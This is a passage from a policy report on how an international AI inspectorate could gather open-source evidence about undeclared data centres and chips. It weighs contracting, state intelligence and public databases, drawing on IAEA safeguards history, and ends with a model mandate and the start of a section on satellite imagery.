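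The other contract was for a detailed commentary on the IAEA's inspection agreements, including how they apply to open-source information. Work began in late 2004, with a first draft due by the end of 2005. It stalled because there were disagreements about scope and the agency had other priorities. Work halted in 2007 and resumed in 2009. In October 2011 the consultant, Richard Hooper, travelled to Vienna to continue it. A junior IAEA officer spent two and a half weeks compiling more than 1,000 pages of legal opinions for him. Hooper was still working on the first draft in the spring of 2012.

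King's had no such trouble with its abstracts and profiles, which it could write from published sources. The difference suggests that contracting works best for work of this kind. It also shows that a contractor needs someone inside the inspectorate with time to write clear requests, send examples and answer questions. An inspectorate that contracted out all its collection would still need a few people who understood the work well enough to commission it.

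Waiting for donors can also cancel out the speed advantage of contracting. The UK accepted the IAEA's request for the trade research in December 2011, but the proposal's number begins with 09, which suggests the agency drafted it in 2009. King's could start promptly because it was already running a similar project for the British government, yet its first reports for the IAEA were not due until 2012/13. An inspectorate that wanted analysis within months would need its own money and the power to sign contracts.

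### Who could do the work on AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, chips and computing power, is an obvious candidate for a contract. It also tracks large data centres, using satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate how much power each site has and how many chips it could run. An inspectorate would use much the same method to look for undeclared sites. But most of the sites Epoch tracks are ones that their owners have announced or that journalists have covered, and a government that wanted to hide a site would leave fewer documents to work from.

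Universities could supply language skills and regional knowledge, as King's College London did for the IAEA, and policy institutes such as RAND already study how to verify AI agreements. Commercial firms sell company records, shipping data and translation. Few of these organizations would cover everything, so the inspectorate would probably need several, each with a narrow task.

Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group in Vienna, is a model of an independent organisation that works close to a verification body without belonging to it. Its paper for an IAEA safeguards symposium, *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*, proposes a code of ethics for both non-governmental groups and verification organisations. An inspectorate could attach a similar code to its contracts, so that staff and suppliers followed the same rules on matters such as naming private individuals.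 In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA also invites universities, foundations, non-governmental organisations and companies to work with it.

The inspectorate could choose between bidders by testing them. The IAEA already does something similar with laboratories. When Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment bought a new instrument to analyse inspection samples, it had to send the agency a report showing that the instrument worked before using it on them. For open-source work, a willing state could let the inspectorate check bidders' results against its declaration. Bidders would search for the state's data centres without seeing the declaration, and the inspectorate would count how many they found. The IAEA ran a similar exercise on Iraq at a workshop in September 2000, where experts compared what the agency had by then learned about the country's secret programme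 with what they could have found in open sources before the 1991 war. Baute wrote that the exercise showed both the power and the limits of such sources, including doubts about their credibility.

A test of this kind would also give a first estimate of the detection rate that Pabian and colleagues call unknown. The estimate would be too high, though, because a state that volunteers its declaration has probably not tried to hide anything.

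### Revealing what the inspectorate suspects

Critics of contracting worry most that requests will reveal the inspectorate's suspicions. Support programmes increase this risk because a government sees the proposal before any contractor does. A direct contract keeps government officials out of the process, but the contractor would still know what the inspectorate suspects.

The inspectorate could conceal which place interests it by commissioning research on a wider area. The monthly abstracts from King's covered a whole region, so the researchers could infer little about which country worried the IAEA. An AI inspectorate could likewise request the permits for all 12 provinces of a country when it cared about only one. This would require 12 times as much reading. Follow-up questions about one province would reveal the inspectorate's interest, so its own staff would have to research those.

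Split tasking goes a step further. One contractor might collect a region's electricity permits and another its job advertisements, and only the inspectorate would combine them. The contractors could not see the pattern, but they also could not use each other's material to point out what had been missed.

Even the list of countries in a contract can reveal sensitive information. Under a service agreement published by the BBC (2016), BBC Monitoring, which follows foreign media for the BBC and the British government, must provide specified levels of service for countries in three priority groups. It must also maintain enough global coverage to respond to unforeseen crises. An inspectorate would want both terms, since its needs will change suddenly. But if it ranked countries by how much it distrusted them and the ranking leaked, it would offend the governments near the top. Ranking countries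 by something public, such as their total computing power, would avoid that.

### Depending on one government

A contractor funded by one government can lose that money for reasons unrelated to the inspectorate. In October 2015 the IAEA had to spend a British gift to keep King's at work through 2016, and the British programme said only that it "anticipates" offering another. Since the late 1990s, the WHO had run a similar risk by using reports from Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scanned the world's news for outbreaks. The network stopped sending alerts in 2019, after Canadian managers changed who had to approve them, a decision the WHO did not control. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2021 that the network had issued no alert about the virus that caused COVID-19.

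Private suppliers can also withdraw. In November 2010 the British company QinetiQ announced that, for commercial reasons, it would close one of the laboratories that analysed inspection samples for the IAEA. The work continued because the UK already had a second laboratory for these samples, AWE, and the British government was willing to organise the transfer. AWE took over the technique and hired some of QinetiQ's staff.

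There is a case for hiring two independent suppliers, at least for the countries that matter most, because each would catch some of the other's omissions. If each missed the traces of a hidden site half the time, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it only a quarter of the time. If the chance that a site existed was 10 per cent beforehand, one search that found nothing would lower it to about 5 per cent, and two would lower it to about 3 per cent. The gain shrinks if both suppliers search the same databases with the same terms. A contract should therefore require each supplier to disclose its sources to the inspectorate, which could then choose suppliers whose sources differed.

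Contracting researchers in several countries would also make it harder for members to complain that one government's researchers were shaping the evidence. The IAEA's list of open-source tasks for 2012–2013 included some from Russia and South Africa as well as the United States and its allies. China was not on that list, though it had a support programme by 2015/16. An AI inspectorate that relied mainly on American and British institutes for its analysis would have difficulty persuading China that it was neutral, however careful the work.

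### Interests in AI companies

Researchers who know AI well often take money from the companies an inspectorate would watch, or hope to work for them. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and in December 2024 announced a high score on it for one of its own models. Epoch disclosed the funding only at about that time, and later said that its contract had restricted what it could disclose and that it should have been more open. An inspectorate could hardly defend a report on one company's data centres, even an accurate one, if its author had an undisclosed contract with that company or a rival.

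A contract could require the supplier to list all its funders, including those covered by confidentiality agreements, and to update the list during the work. It could also bar the supplier from tasks that concern a funder's sites. These terms should extend to partners and subcontractors. BBC Monitoring, for example, relies partly on Open Source Enterprise, a US government service, for its worldwide coverage. A supplier to an inspectorate might rely on a similar partner and not think to mention it.

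A complete ban on industry links would go too far. By late 2011 the King's trade project had dealt with hundreds of companies and gathered views from 75 to 100 British ones, and those contacts were part of its value. Staff analysts can have industry ties too, since they may have come from an AI company or hope to join one. The inspectorate can set rules for its own staff directly, but for a contractor it has to write the rules into the agreement and then check that they are followed.

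### When the contract ends

During a long contract, the supplier's staff build up knowledge that the inspectorate may lose when the contract ends. The staff who moved from QinetiQ to AWE took some of their knowledge with them, but an inspectorate cannot count on a departing supplier's analysts joining the next supplier.

The usual remedy is for the inspectorate to own the data, which has to include more than the finished reports. Web pages disappear, so the contractor should hand over a dated copy of every document it used, along with its search terms and translations. It should also hand over the leads it rejected and its reasons, because a later analyst may need to reopen one of them. If the contractor sent this material every month, the inspectorate would have most of it even if the contractor closed without warning. A commercial database may forbid subscribers to pass copies to anyone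 else, so the inspectorate would have to negotiate that right at the start, or hold the subscription itself and let the contractor use it.

Written records will not preserve everything. If the old and new suppliers overlapped for several months, their analysts could talk to each other, but the inspectorate would have to pay both suppliers during that time.

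## The case for leaving collection to states or to a public database

An inspectorate would spend least on collection if others did it and shared what they found. States could do this, since many already run satellites and intelligence services for their own purposes. Independent researchers could also build a public database of evidence about AI development. In either case, the inspectorate might not need an open-source unit.

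### A treaty that relies on national intelligence

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows in detail how state collection might work. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic a computer performs) and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the state has declared. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

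An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the coalition, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it from day to day. The technical body's Information Consolidation division would be the closest equivalent to an open-source unit. It would receive information from governments' own monitoring and intelligence work, and the technical body would also run confidential channels for whistleblowers. The division's analysis could prompt the council to consider an inspection. But the draft deliberately does not give the technical body its own intelligence-gathering capability, which Scher and colleagues say would be unprecedented at the level needed to reassure states.

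Under Article X, the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort, based on their existing intelligence services, to supplement the technical body's work. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered, but neither country would have to share everything with it in return. A party that discovers a training run above the thresholds would have to report and halt it, but this clause seems to cover only runs on the party's own territory, since a state normally can't halt runs elsewhere.

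The same article protects "national technical means", the arms-control term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence collection. Parties would use these to check one another, and would promise not to interfere with them or deliberately conceal anything from them. A state could not jam a satellite or disguise a data centre as a warehouse. A state could probably still close a company register to foreign readers, because the draft's definition does not mention public records. A duty to keep those records accessible would need its own article.

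The definition includes cyber and signals collection, which could cause trouble in negotiations because few governments would agree to leave foreign hackers undisturbed. The draft requires collection to be consistent with international law, but governments disagree about which intrusions that law allows.

Scher and colleagues borrowed the wording on national technical means from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They cite similar clauses in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 and New START of 2010. Three of these four were agreements between Washington and Moscow, in which each side gathered its own evidence and reached its own verdict. Those three show that rivals can agree to let each other observe them, but they are a poor guide for a body with dozens of members, many of which have no reconnaissance satellites.

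The IAEA is the better precedent for a body with a larger membership. Scher and colleagues note that the agency used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment, and demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) instead credits Iranian whistleblowers with revealing the Iranian programme. In both accounts, outsiders supplied important information and IAEA inspectors checked it.

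### What states can do that a new body cannot

Intelligence services can recruit informants, intercept messages and follow payments, which an open-source analyst may not do. These methods matter most for smuggled chips, which leave few public records unless a case reaches court. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

Intelligence services can also find large data centres. According to the same researchers, one with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and the services could probably locate one with about 10,000. The researchers are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

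Those limits may become more of a problem over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and services might no longer be able to find it. The draft would restrict research partly to prevent this.

States could also start at once. The draft gives them 120 days to find their own clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. Its staged plan starts monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth. Nobody could recruit and train a new team of analysts in that time; the IAEA took about 15 years to build its open-source work. The plan is conceivable only because governments would have begun tracking chips before the treaty took effect.

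Scher and Thiergart likewise rate the use of national satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. But they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

Governments already pay for these services, so the inspectorate would need money only to receive and protect what they sent. Scher and colleagues also see no need to require states to spy, because a state that feared superintelligence would watch its rivals anyway. That argument is convincing for the United States and China, but less so for a modest data centre in a country that neither sees as a threat.

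### The problem of selection

Smaller members, and any state accused of cheating, would have to trust a rival's choice of what to report. Suppose an intelligence service knows of five undeclared data centres, three in rival countries and two in friendly ones, and reports only the three in rival countries. The inspectorate correctly confirms all three reports, but its members now believe that only one side cheats.

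Checking reports can expose false ones, as it did when the IAEA examined the documents about Iraq in 2003, but it cannot expose omissions. To find the other two sites, the inspectorate would have to run its own searches and look equally hard at friendly and rival countries.

An intelligence service may withhold information for nonpolitical reasons, such as protecting an informant or hiding how much detail its satellites can capture. Intelligence partners also commonly follow a "third party rule", which forbids recipients from passing on information without the originator's permission. An inspectorate that accepted this rule might have to question a government without showing it the evidence.

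States also decide when to share their intelligence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security devices for AI chips, cites Operation Outside the Box as an example of intelligence agencies identifying an undeclared nuclear site for the IAEA. In that operation, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007. The IAEA did not receive the intelligence until April 2008, when there was no intact building left to inspect.

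The draft treaty protects the United States and China from each other's selective use of evidence, because each has its own intelligence and full access to the technical body's files. Other parties have no right to see those files. The council may invite parties of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive material.

The council would also control challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Both countries would have to approve each one, so neither could send inspectors into a third country on its own evidence. But either could veto a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these visits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are harder to block. Those go ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop them.

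The arrangement depends on both powers joining, and neither signed the September 2026 statement launched by Finland and Norway. If the signatories founded an inspectorate by themselves, it would have to rely on intelligence services with less reach, or on intelligence from the United States, which would not be a member.

### A database that needs no treaty

A public database would avoid this dependence on governments. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses in State evaluation and looked for a counterpart to each in AI. She judged them on four kinds of feasibility:

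- Technical: how complex the tool would be to put in place.
- Institutional: whether it needs several governments to cooperate, or one party could develop it alone.
- Political: who would be interested, willing and able to use it.
- Temporal: whether it could be ready within about a year, or would take years or decades.

She discusses three of the tools at length, and her ratings fall as the number of parties who have to cooperate rises.

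| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Whose cooperation it needs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System (OSIS), the internal database | A public database of material on AI models and hardware | Only that of its builders and funders | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report more than they must | Developers publish more about computing use, audits and safety tests | AI developers | Medium |
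| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised account of a facility's nuclear material | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Developers or data-centre operators, and a body with the power to demand the list | Low |

Krawec's "OSIS for AI" would gather news, official publications, company announcements, leaks, patents, scientific papers, social media posts and shipping information on hardware. Its builders would label each item by country, company, model and hardware. Because all of this is already public, neither states nor developers would have to consent. She expects that individual researchers with enough funding could build it much faster than governments or international organisations.

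Her high rating is persuasive as a judgement of how easily someone could start a database. None of her four criteria measures whether a tool would detect a violation, so a database could meet them all and never reveal a hidden data centre. She says that coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete". She expects the database to improve general awareness, show trends in how companies release models, and provide reports of safety and security incidents. These benefits are useful, but they would not establish whether a state's declaration is complete. She has not built or tested the database, and suggests doing so as future research.

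IAEA analysts can also compare their database with states' declarations, which users of her database could not do. There will be no declarations until there is an AI agreement, and even then the public will probably not see them.

Epoch AI's work gives some idea of how much public evidence can reveal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch identified facilities holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 15 per cent. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It looked only for large facilities, so a wider search would locate more than 15 per cent.

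Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Half a million would fill 50 data centres of 10,000 chips each. They expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail, because smaller sites leave fewer traces. The lack of traces would limit intelligence services as well as a database.

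A public database addresses the problem of selection, because anyone can see what it contains and point out what is missing. *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, an essay on an RWTH Aachen University website, uses the term "societal verification" for checks by people outside governments and international institutions. The essay presents these checks as a complement to the IAEA, which it says "cannot monitor everything".

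A public database also has drawbacks. A government with a secret site could search the database to learn whether anyone had noticed the site, or submit false entries about a rival. The database would hold more entries about countries with a free press and public planning records than about secretive ones, which might make the more open countries look worse.

### What the inspectorate would still have to do

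Under either plan, the inspectorate's staff would still have to test the information they received. An intelligence service might report that a warehouse contains 10,000 chips but not say how it knows. A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts, so staff could look for a grid connection, a tender for cooling equipment or a company that had leased the building. They would need to be good at this kind of open-source analysis. If they found nothing, they would have to decide whether the site was well hidden or the report was wrong.

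A public database makes its sources visible, but it may contain thousands of entries, and someone with access to the declarations has to find the few that matter. Baker and colleagues expect news reports and social media posts to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites, which volunteers cannot carry out.

Someone would also have to rank a long list of suspected sites, because the MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If the inspectorate had no analysts, the governments that supplied the reports would in effect do the ranking. With a public database, the most vocal campaigners might decide the order. Staff who knew both the public evidence and the confidential file could give the council reasons to visit one site before another.

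The last task is to keep a record. The draft requires each party to update its register of chip clusters every 90 days. If a whistleblower came forward in 2031 about a site that opened in 2028, staff would need the register and the public evidence from that time. An intelligence service could refuse to reopen its files, and a volunteer database might have lost its funding by then. The inspectorate would need to keep its own copies, as it would with contractors' work.

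## The mandate: what the unit may collect, who directs it and who sees its work

A government that lets inspectors into its data centres may still object to a unit that studies the country between visits. Inspectors visit on agreed terms and look at what the agreement covers, while the unit works all year without entering the country and keeps what it finds. It therefore needs a mandate, meaning written rules on what it may collect, who directs it and who sees the results. The three options differ first in the mandate they need. In-house analysts need the broadest one, while contractors need only an order for each task. If states or the public do the collecting, the inspectorate needs permission only to receive and check what they send.

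### The dispute over the "State-level concept"

IAEA members had a version of this argument between 2012 and 2014, over the "State-level concept". Under this concept, the agency plans inspections around everything it knows about a country's nuclear activities, instead of treating each facility separately. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* traces the term to a 2005 Board document and notes that the agency was already applying the concept to some states by then. According to Mayhew, no member seriously challenged it until the Board met in June 2012, when Russia's delegation accused the secretariat of deciding how to inspect countries "behind closed doors".

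Mayhew offers several reasons for the timing. In June 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its agreement, relying largely on American intelligence, and some governments either had not known that the IAEA used such material or disliked its doing so. Staff had also begun to speak of "information-driven" safeguards, which a few members took to mean inspections driven by intelligence services. The agency dropped the phrase after 2011. Its 2011 annual report described evaluation groups and other working details more fully than before, which made established practice look new.

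The Director General's first explanation, an August 2013 report (GOV/2013/38), made matters worse. Some states feared that the concept was a "back door" to the wider access that only an Additional Protocol allows. Others objected to the "State-specific factors" that staff consider when they plan inspections. These included how well a state cooperates, which seemed hard to measure and open to political judgement, and the quality of its own nuclear accounting, which might count against developing countries. Senior officials added to these concerns by contradicting one another about whether the concept differed from an earlier scheme.

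The secretariat then asked members for written questions and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. The result was GOV/2014/41, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), about 60 pages long. In it the secretariat promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. It limited the State-specific factors to six and based them on facts. For example, staff would judge cooperation by whether reports arrived on time and whether inspectors got visas. They would also study how a state could obtain material for a weapon, but would not judge whether it intended to.

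The critics gained promises about method but little control over it. The secretariat remained free to use open sources and information from other governments, and to decide which items mattered. To answer the fear that intelligence dominated the process, it pointed to the volume of routine reporting, including about 700,000 accounting entries a year from states. But one tip can matter more than thousands of routine entries, so this did not settle the complaint about how the secretariat selected information, which Russia's governor was still making that October.

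Some delegates wanted a firmer limit. In a General Conference committee, they debated a clause on what should "continue to be the primary basis for drawing conclusions" (IAEA, 2014). The safeguards resolution that the conference adopted ten years later, *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (IAEA, 2024), does not rank sources this way. It repeats the 2014 assurances that the agency may use only objective factors, must leave out political considerations, and may use what it learns about a state only to apply that state's own safeguards agreement.

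The secretariat has kept refining the method. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a report by the Director General, describes a revised procedure in which staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapons material. The routes fall into three groups (two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more), and shorter routes get more inspection effort. By mid-2025 staff had applied the procedure to 45 states. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, had helped define the model secret facility on which the estimates are based. The secretariat had also explained the procedure informally to 25 Board members and repeated that nobody's rights or obligations had changed. But the head of the safeguards department, not the Board, still approves each state's inspection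 plan.

Agreement among members has become harder to reach since then. The IAEA (2025) list of documents from the September 2025 General Conference includes 16 resolutions, but not the usual one on strengthening safeguards. A year later, Russia's mission in Vienna announced that the conference had adopted none of its five traditional resolutions (RIA Novosti, *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций*, 2026). The 2024 text therefore appears to be the latest that members have agreed on.

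The agency has also faced a new accusation of bias. In September 2026, 23 of the Board's 35 members voted to refer Iran's nuclear programme to the UN Security Council. Before the vote, China, Russia and Iran accused the agency of politicising a technical question, as LB.ua's *США провели через МАГАТЕ резолюцію щодо ядерної програми Ірану* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. That dispute is about how the Board used the agency's findings, so no rule about sources would have prevented it.

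IAEA staff could change their methods without the Board's approval, and many members understood the result only after it had contributed to a finding against one of them. An AI inspectorate could instead ask its members to approve the rules for research before it has studied any member, when no government would yet know which rules would hurt it. Some governments would probably refuse, and the founders would learn early whether they could have a research office at all.

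### What states have accepted in other treaties

Treaties offer more precedent for international inspectors than for international researchers. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and on inspectors from an institution 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution much more often, but still less than half the time (47.4 per cent).

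The same researchers found ten clauses, all in bilateral treaties, that forbid interference with a state's own satellites and other national means of collection. Scher and colleagues cite a similar clause in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral, so the Uppsala count must omit it or classify it differently. The Uppsala analysis came out of a two-day research event, so its figures are best read as preliminary.

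A second count, of 128 agreements in the same database, compared powers to monitor with powers to contest a finding. Agreements with stronger monitoring powers tended to impose heavier compliance burdens, but their powers to contest did not increase as much. Agreements with many members offered more room for consultation but weaker inspection. Such a count can show whether a treaty contains an appeal procedure, but not whether a small state could use it against a large one. Still, the pattern is a reason to include a right to answer findings in an AI agreement from the start, since negotiators do not seem to add one routinely.

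### What the unit may read

A mandate must not let analysts use all data that is lawfully for sale, because some of it is highly intrusive. For example, data brokers sell mobile phone location records that could show who sleeps near a remote data centre.

Ordinary paid databases should cause little trouble. In 2014 the IAEA subscribed to Factiva, which holds news and company information, and to Web of Science, an index of scientific papers. It also had contracts with about 20 suppliers of satellite images. But if an AI inspectorate relies on a paid record, the state concerned may be unable to look it up. The unit should have to show the state the record itself, so it must buy a licence that allows this.

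Leaked files are harder to set rules for. Suppose someone posts a stolen list of a cloud company's chip purchases and newspapers print it. If the mandate bans leaked material, the unit has to ignore the list even though it is public. But if analysts can use leaks freely, an intelligence service could post its own material anonymously and wait for the inspectorate to cite it. A compromise is to let analysts use a leak as a lead but require independent confirmation before they raise the matter with a state. The unit would then have to drop some true leads because the stolen file was the only proof.

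The simplest rule for social media would let analysts read public posts but bar them from opening accounts under false names or using a pretext to join private groups. They would miss some useful conversations, but the inspectorate could disclose all its methods to the government it was questioning.

Personal data deserves the strictest rule. If 30 chip engineers change jobs and move to the same small town, analysts can find this good lead in public career profiles. But a file of named engineers could help their own government find out who had revealed a secret project. The unit could record the number of moves, the employers and the town, and delete the names once a second analyst had checked the count. Deleting the names would make the lead harder to reopen years later. For cases the treaty's drafters did not foresee, analysts could follow a code of ethics like the one proposed in *Navigating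 Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*.

### Who sets the tasks, and for which countries

Whoever chooses the unit's questions has more influence over the results than whoever writes the reports. A council of member states could choose them, but powerful members could then keep the unit away from themselves and their allies, or point it at a rival. Analysts who chose their own questions would be freer from governments, but nobody outside the unit could correct their blind spots. Letting the head of the inspectorate choose is a reasonable compromise, as long as governments cannot give that person orders. The IAEA's statute already forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency.

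Governments would still make suggestions, and some would be useful. The unit could log each suggestion, the government that made it and what the head decided, and show the log to all members once a year. Other members could then ask a government why it had requested 40 studies of one neighbour.

Some tasks could start automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have historically not used their right to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in computing data should trigger these inspections, so that no state has to make an accusation. Automatic triggers would be easier to accept for open-source research, because searching public records requires nothing from the country concerned. For example, a new grid connection above 50 megawatts at an undeclared site could trigger a review in any country.

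The IAEA is a poor model for equal coverage. Under a standard inspection agreement, its staff look for undeclared activity anywhere in the state. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the United States and China, have voluntary agreements instead, and the agency's conclusions about them cover only nuclear material in facilities selected for inspection. The IAEA has not yet decided whether to apply its revised procedure to these states. An AI agreement built that way would cover every country except the two with the largest AI industries, so other governments would have little reason to accept it.

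Equal coverage could mean applying the same thresholds to every party. The unit would ask the same questions about any two countries with similar amounts of computing power, and would review every party at least once a year. It would spend fewer hours on a country with one small data centre than on the United States, because there is less to study. It would probably still find more about countries with open records, so each review should state which sources the analysts searched and which they could not reach.

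### The state's chance to answer

When IAEA staff receive information that casts doubt on a state's declaration, they always ask the state for clarification first. The IAEA gives two examples from open sources. A purchased satellite image may show buildings missing from the state's map of a site, or a scientific paper may describe work with nuclear material that the state's inventory leaves out. Many such discrepancies have ordinary explanations, and a mistaken accusation is hard to withdraw once 100 governments have read it.

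The drawback is that asking a state about a finding also warns it. The state could load several thousand AI chips onto lorries within days, whereas it couldn't quickly move a reactor. The inspectorate's head might therefore need permission to delay the question until inspectors had requested a visit, with a firm limit on the delay. The state must also have a deadline for its reply, say 30 days. The finding should go to the council with the reply, or without it if the state misses the deadline.

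Staff should not be able to use the exchange as a reason to stay silent. In Egypt's case, Goldschmidt complained that the secretariat had told the Board too little and too late. A fixed timetable would protect analysts from their managers' caution and states from hasty accusations.

### Keeping intelligence separate

The IAEA's evaluation groups weigh information from other governments together with open sources. Combining them improves judgements but makes the public evidence harder to trust. If an intelligence service tells an analyst where to look and the analyst then finds the site in a commercial image, the image is real, but one government chose the location.

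An AI inspectorate could put a separate office in charge of incoming intelligence. That office would send the open-source unit a question, such as whether there is a data centre near a certain town, but not the document that prompted it. The task log would record that the search began with an outside tip. Separating the office and the unit completely would go too far, because analysts might spend months looking for something a colleague already knew about. Staff preparing the final evaluation of a state would still see both the intelligence and the open-source evidence.

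Information should not flow back from the unit to governments. The unit's files would interest every intelligence service, and a government could reasonably refuse to join if it thought the inspectorate was doing research for its rivals. The MIRI draft treaty would give the United States and China everything, unfiltered. A body that wanted other members' trust could instead require the unit to share anything it gives one government with all the others.

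### What to publish and what to keep secret

The IAEA reports its conclusions about each state to the Board, but most of what the public reads is a short annual statement that the Board must authorise. However, Mayhew notes that the Board's restricted annual report has often reached the public, and the blog Arms Control Law posted the Board document GOV/2014/41 within weeks of its date. Analysts would therefore be wise to write every report as if the state concerned will read it.

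Publishing all of the unit's work would let outsiders correct mistakes, but it would also expose unproven suspicions and show a cheating state which traces to remove. The unit could publish its methods, its main sources and the hours it spent on each country. It would keep open questions confidential. Once a question was closed, it could give all members the public evidence it had used, including any evidence against its conclusion.

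Trade secrets need their own rule, because harmless public facts can add up to a commercial secret. A building permit, a power contract and a supplier's press release may together reveal how many chips a company has and when it plans to expand. The inspectorate could keep such estimates from other members unless they bear on a possible breach. But a company should not be able to claim secrecy for a fact it has published itself, or it could shut down the unit's work by complaining. IAEA employees sign a confidentiality pledge that still binds them after they leave. An AI inspectorate would need the same, since its analysts might well later work for the companies they had studied.

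The treaty could contain the principles, such as a state's right to reply, which the council should not be able to change at will. The list of sources and the numerical thresholds could go in an annex that the council can amend, because AI changes quickly enough that a fixed list of approved databases would soon be out of date.

### A model mandate

The text below is an illustration written for this report, not a proposal from any government, and its numbers are examples. The right-hand column shows what would change if the inspectorate paid outside researchers to collect the information.

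| Clause | Text for a unit of permanent staff | Change if outside researchers collect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The unit looks for public evidence that a declaration is incorrect or incomplete. It does not judge a state's intentions. | None. The contract repeats the clause. |
| Sources | Analysts may use anything they can lawfully read or buy, except records of a private person's movements, health or family. Leaked files may serve as leads but not as evidence. | Researchers do not handle leaked files, because they lack the legal immunity that an international body's staff may have. |
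| Direction | The head of the inspectorate sets tasks and takes no instructions from governments or companies. The unit logs every suggestion. | Staff write each order, and make it broad enough to hide the question behind it. |
| Coverage | The unit reviews every party each year, applies the same thresholds to all, and reports the hours spent on each. | The totals include researchers' hours. |
| Reply | A state has 30 days to answer before a finding goes to the council. The head may delay the question by up to 14 days to arrange a visit. | Only staff contact the state. Researchers see its answer only if it is public. |
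| Intelligence | A separate office receives it and may pass on questions. No government gets anything from the unit that other members do not. | Researchers receive no intelligence, and declare any work they do for an intelligence service. |
| Publication | The unit publishes its methods, main sources and hours each year. Members see the public evidence once a question is closed. | Researchers may publish background studies, but not a suspected site while the question is open. |
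| Confidentiality | Staff compare findings with declarations and remain bound to secrecy after they leave. | Researchers do not see declarations. |

Contracting out the research changes most of the mandate's clauses, mainly by limiting what the researchers may see or do. Member states might accept the small remaining staff unit more readily than a large research office, although the unit would have the same powers to decide what to investigate and whom to question.

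If states or a public database collected the information, the clause on sources would become a rule about what the inspectorate may accept. The inspectorate could not tell the volunteers or the intelligence services which countries to cover. The clauses on reply and confidentiality would have to stay as they are, because a state needs the same protection from a false report whoever wrote it.

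## Satellite imagery: buying pictures and keeping the interpretation in-house

Satellite imagery is the easiest part of open-source work to divide between outsiders and staff. Companies already sell photographs of almost any place on Earth, so a new inspectorate would have no reason to launch its own satellites. It could buy the pictures and have its own analysts study them, as the IAEA does. Those analysts could compare the photographs with the state's declaration, which the model mandate forbids contractors to do. Keeping the analysis in-house would also mean that fewer people learned which sites worried the inspectorate.

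### The blueprint of January 2000

In the late 1990s the IAEA ran workshops and case studies on whether commercial satellite images could help its inspectors. Sweden's support programme paid for a plan, *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation Blueprint of Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2000), which Christer Andersson of the Swedish satellite-image company SSC Satellitbild wrote for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate. A few months earlier, Space Imaging had launched IKONOS, the first civilian satellite that could record details about one metre across. Andersson expected up to four such satellites by 2001, and he expected competition to lower prices.

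The IAEA's safeguards department had already listed five possible uses for images. The table gives each use as Andersson described it, with a possible equivalent for an AI inspectorate.

| Use | What the analysts do | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reference information | Map a known site, combining images with drawings, photographs and maps | A plan of each declared data centre |
| Confirming the agency's information | Measure buildings and compare them with what the state reported | Check that the halls match the declaration |
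| Detecting change | Compare images from different dates, for one site or a whole region | Notice a new hall or substation |
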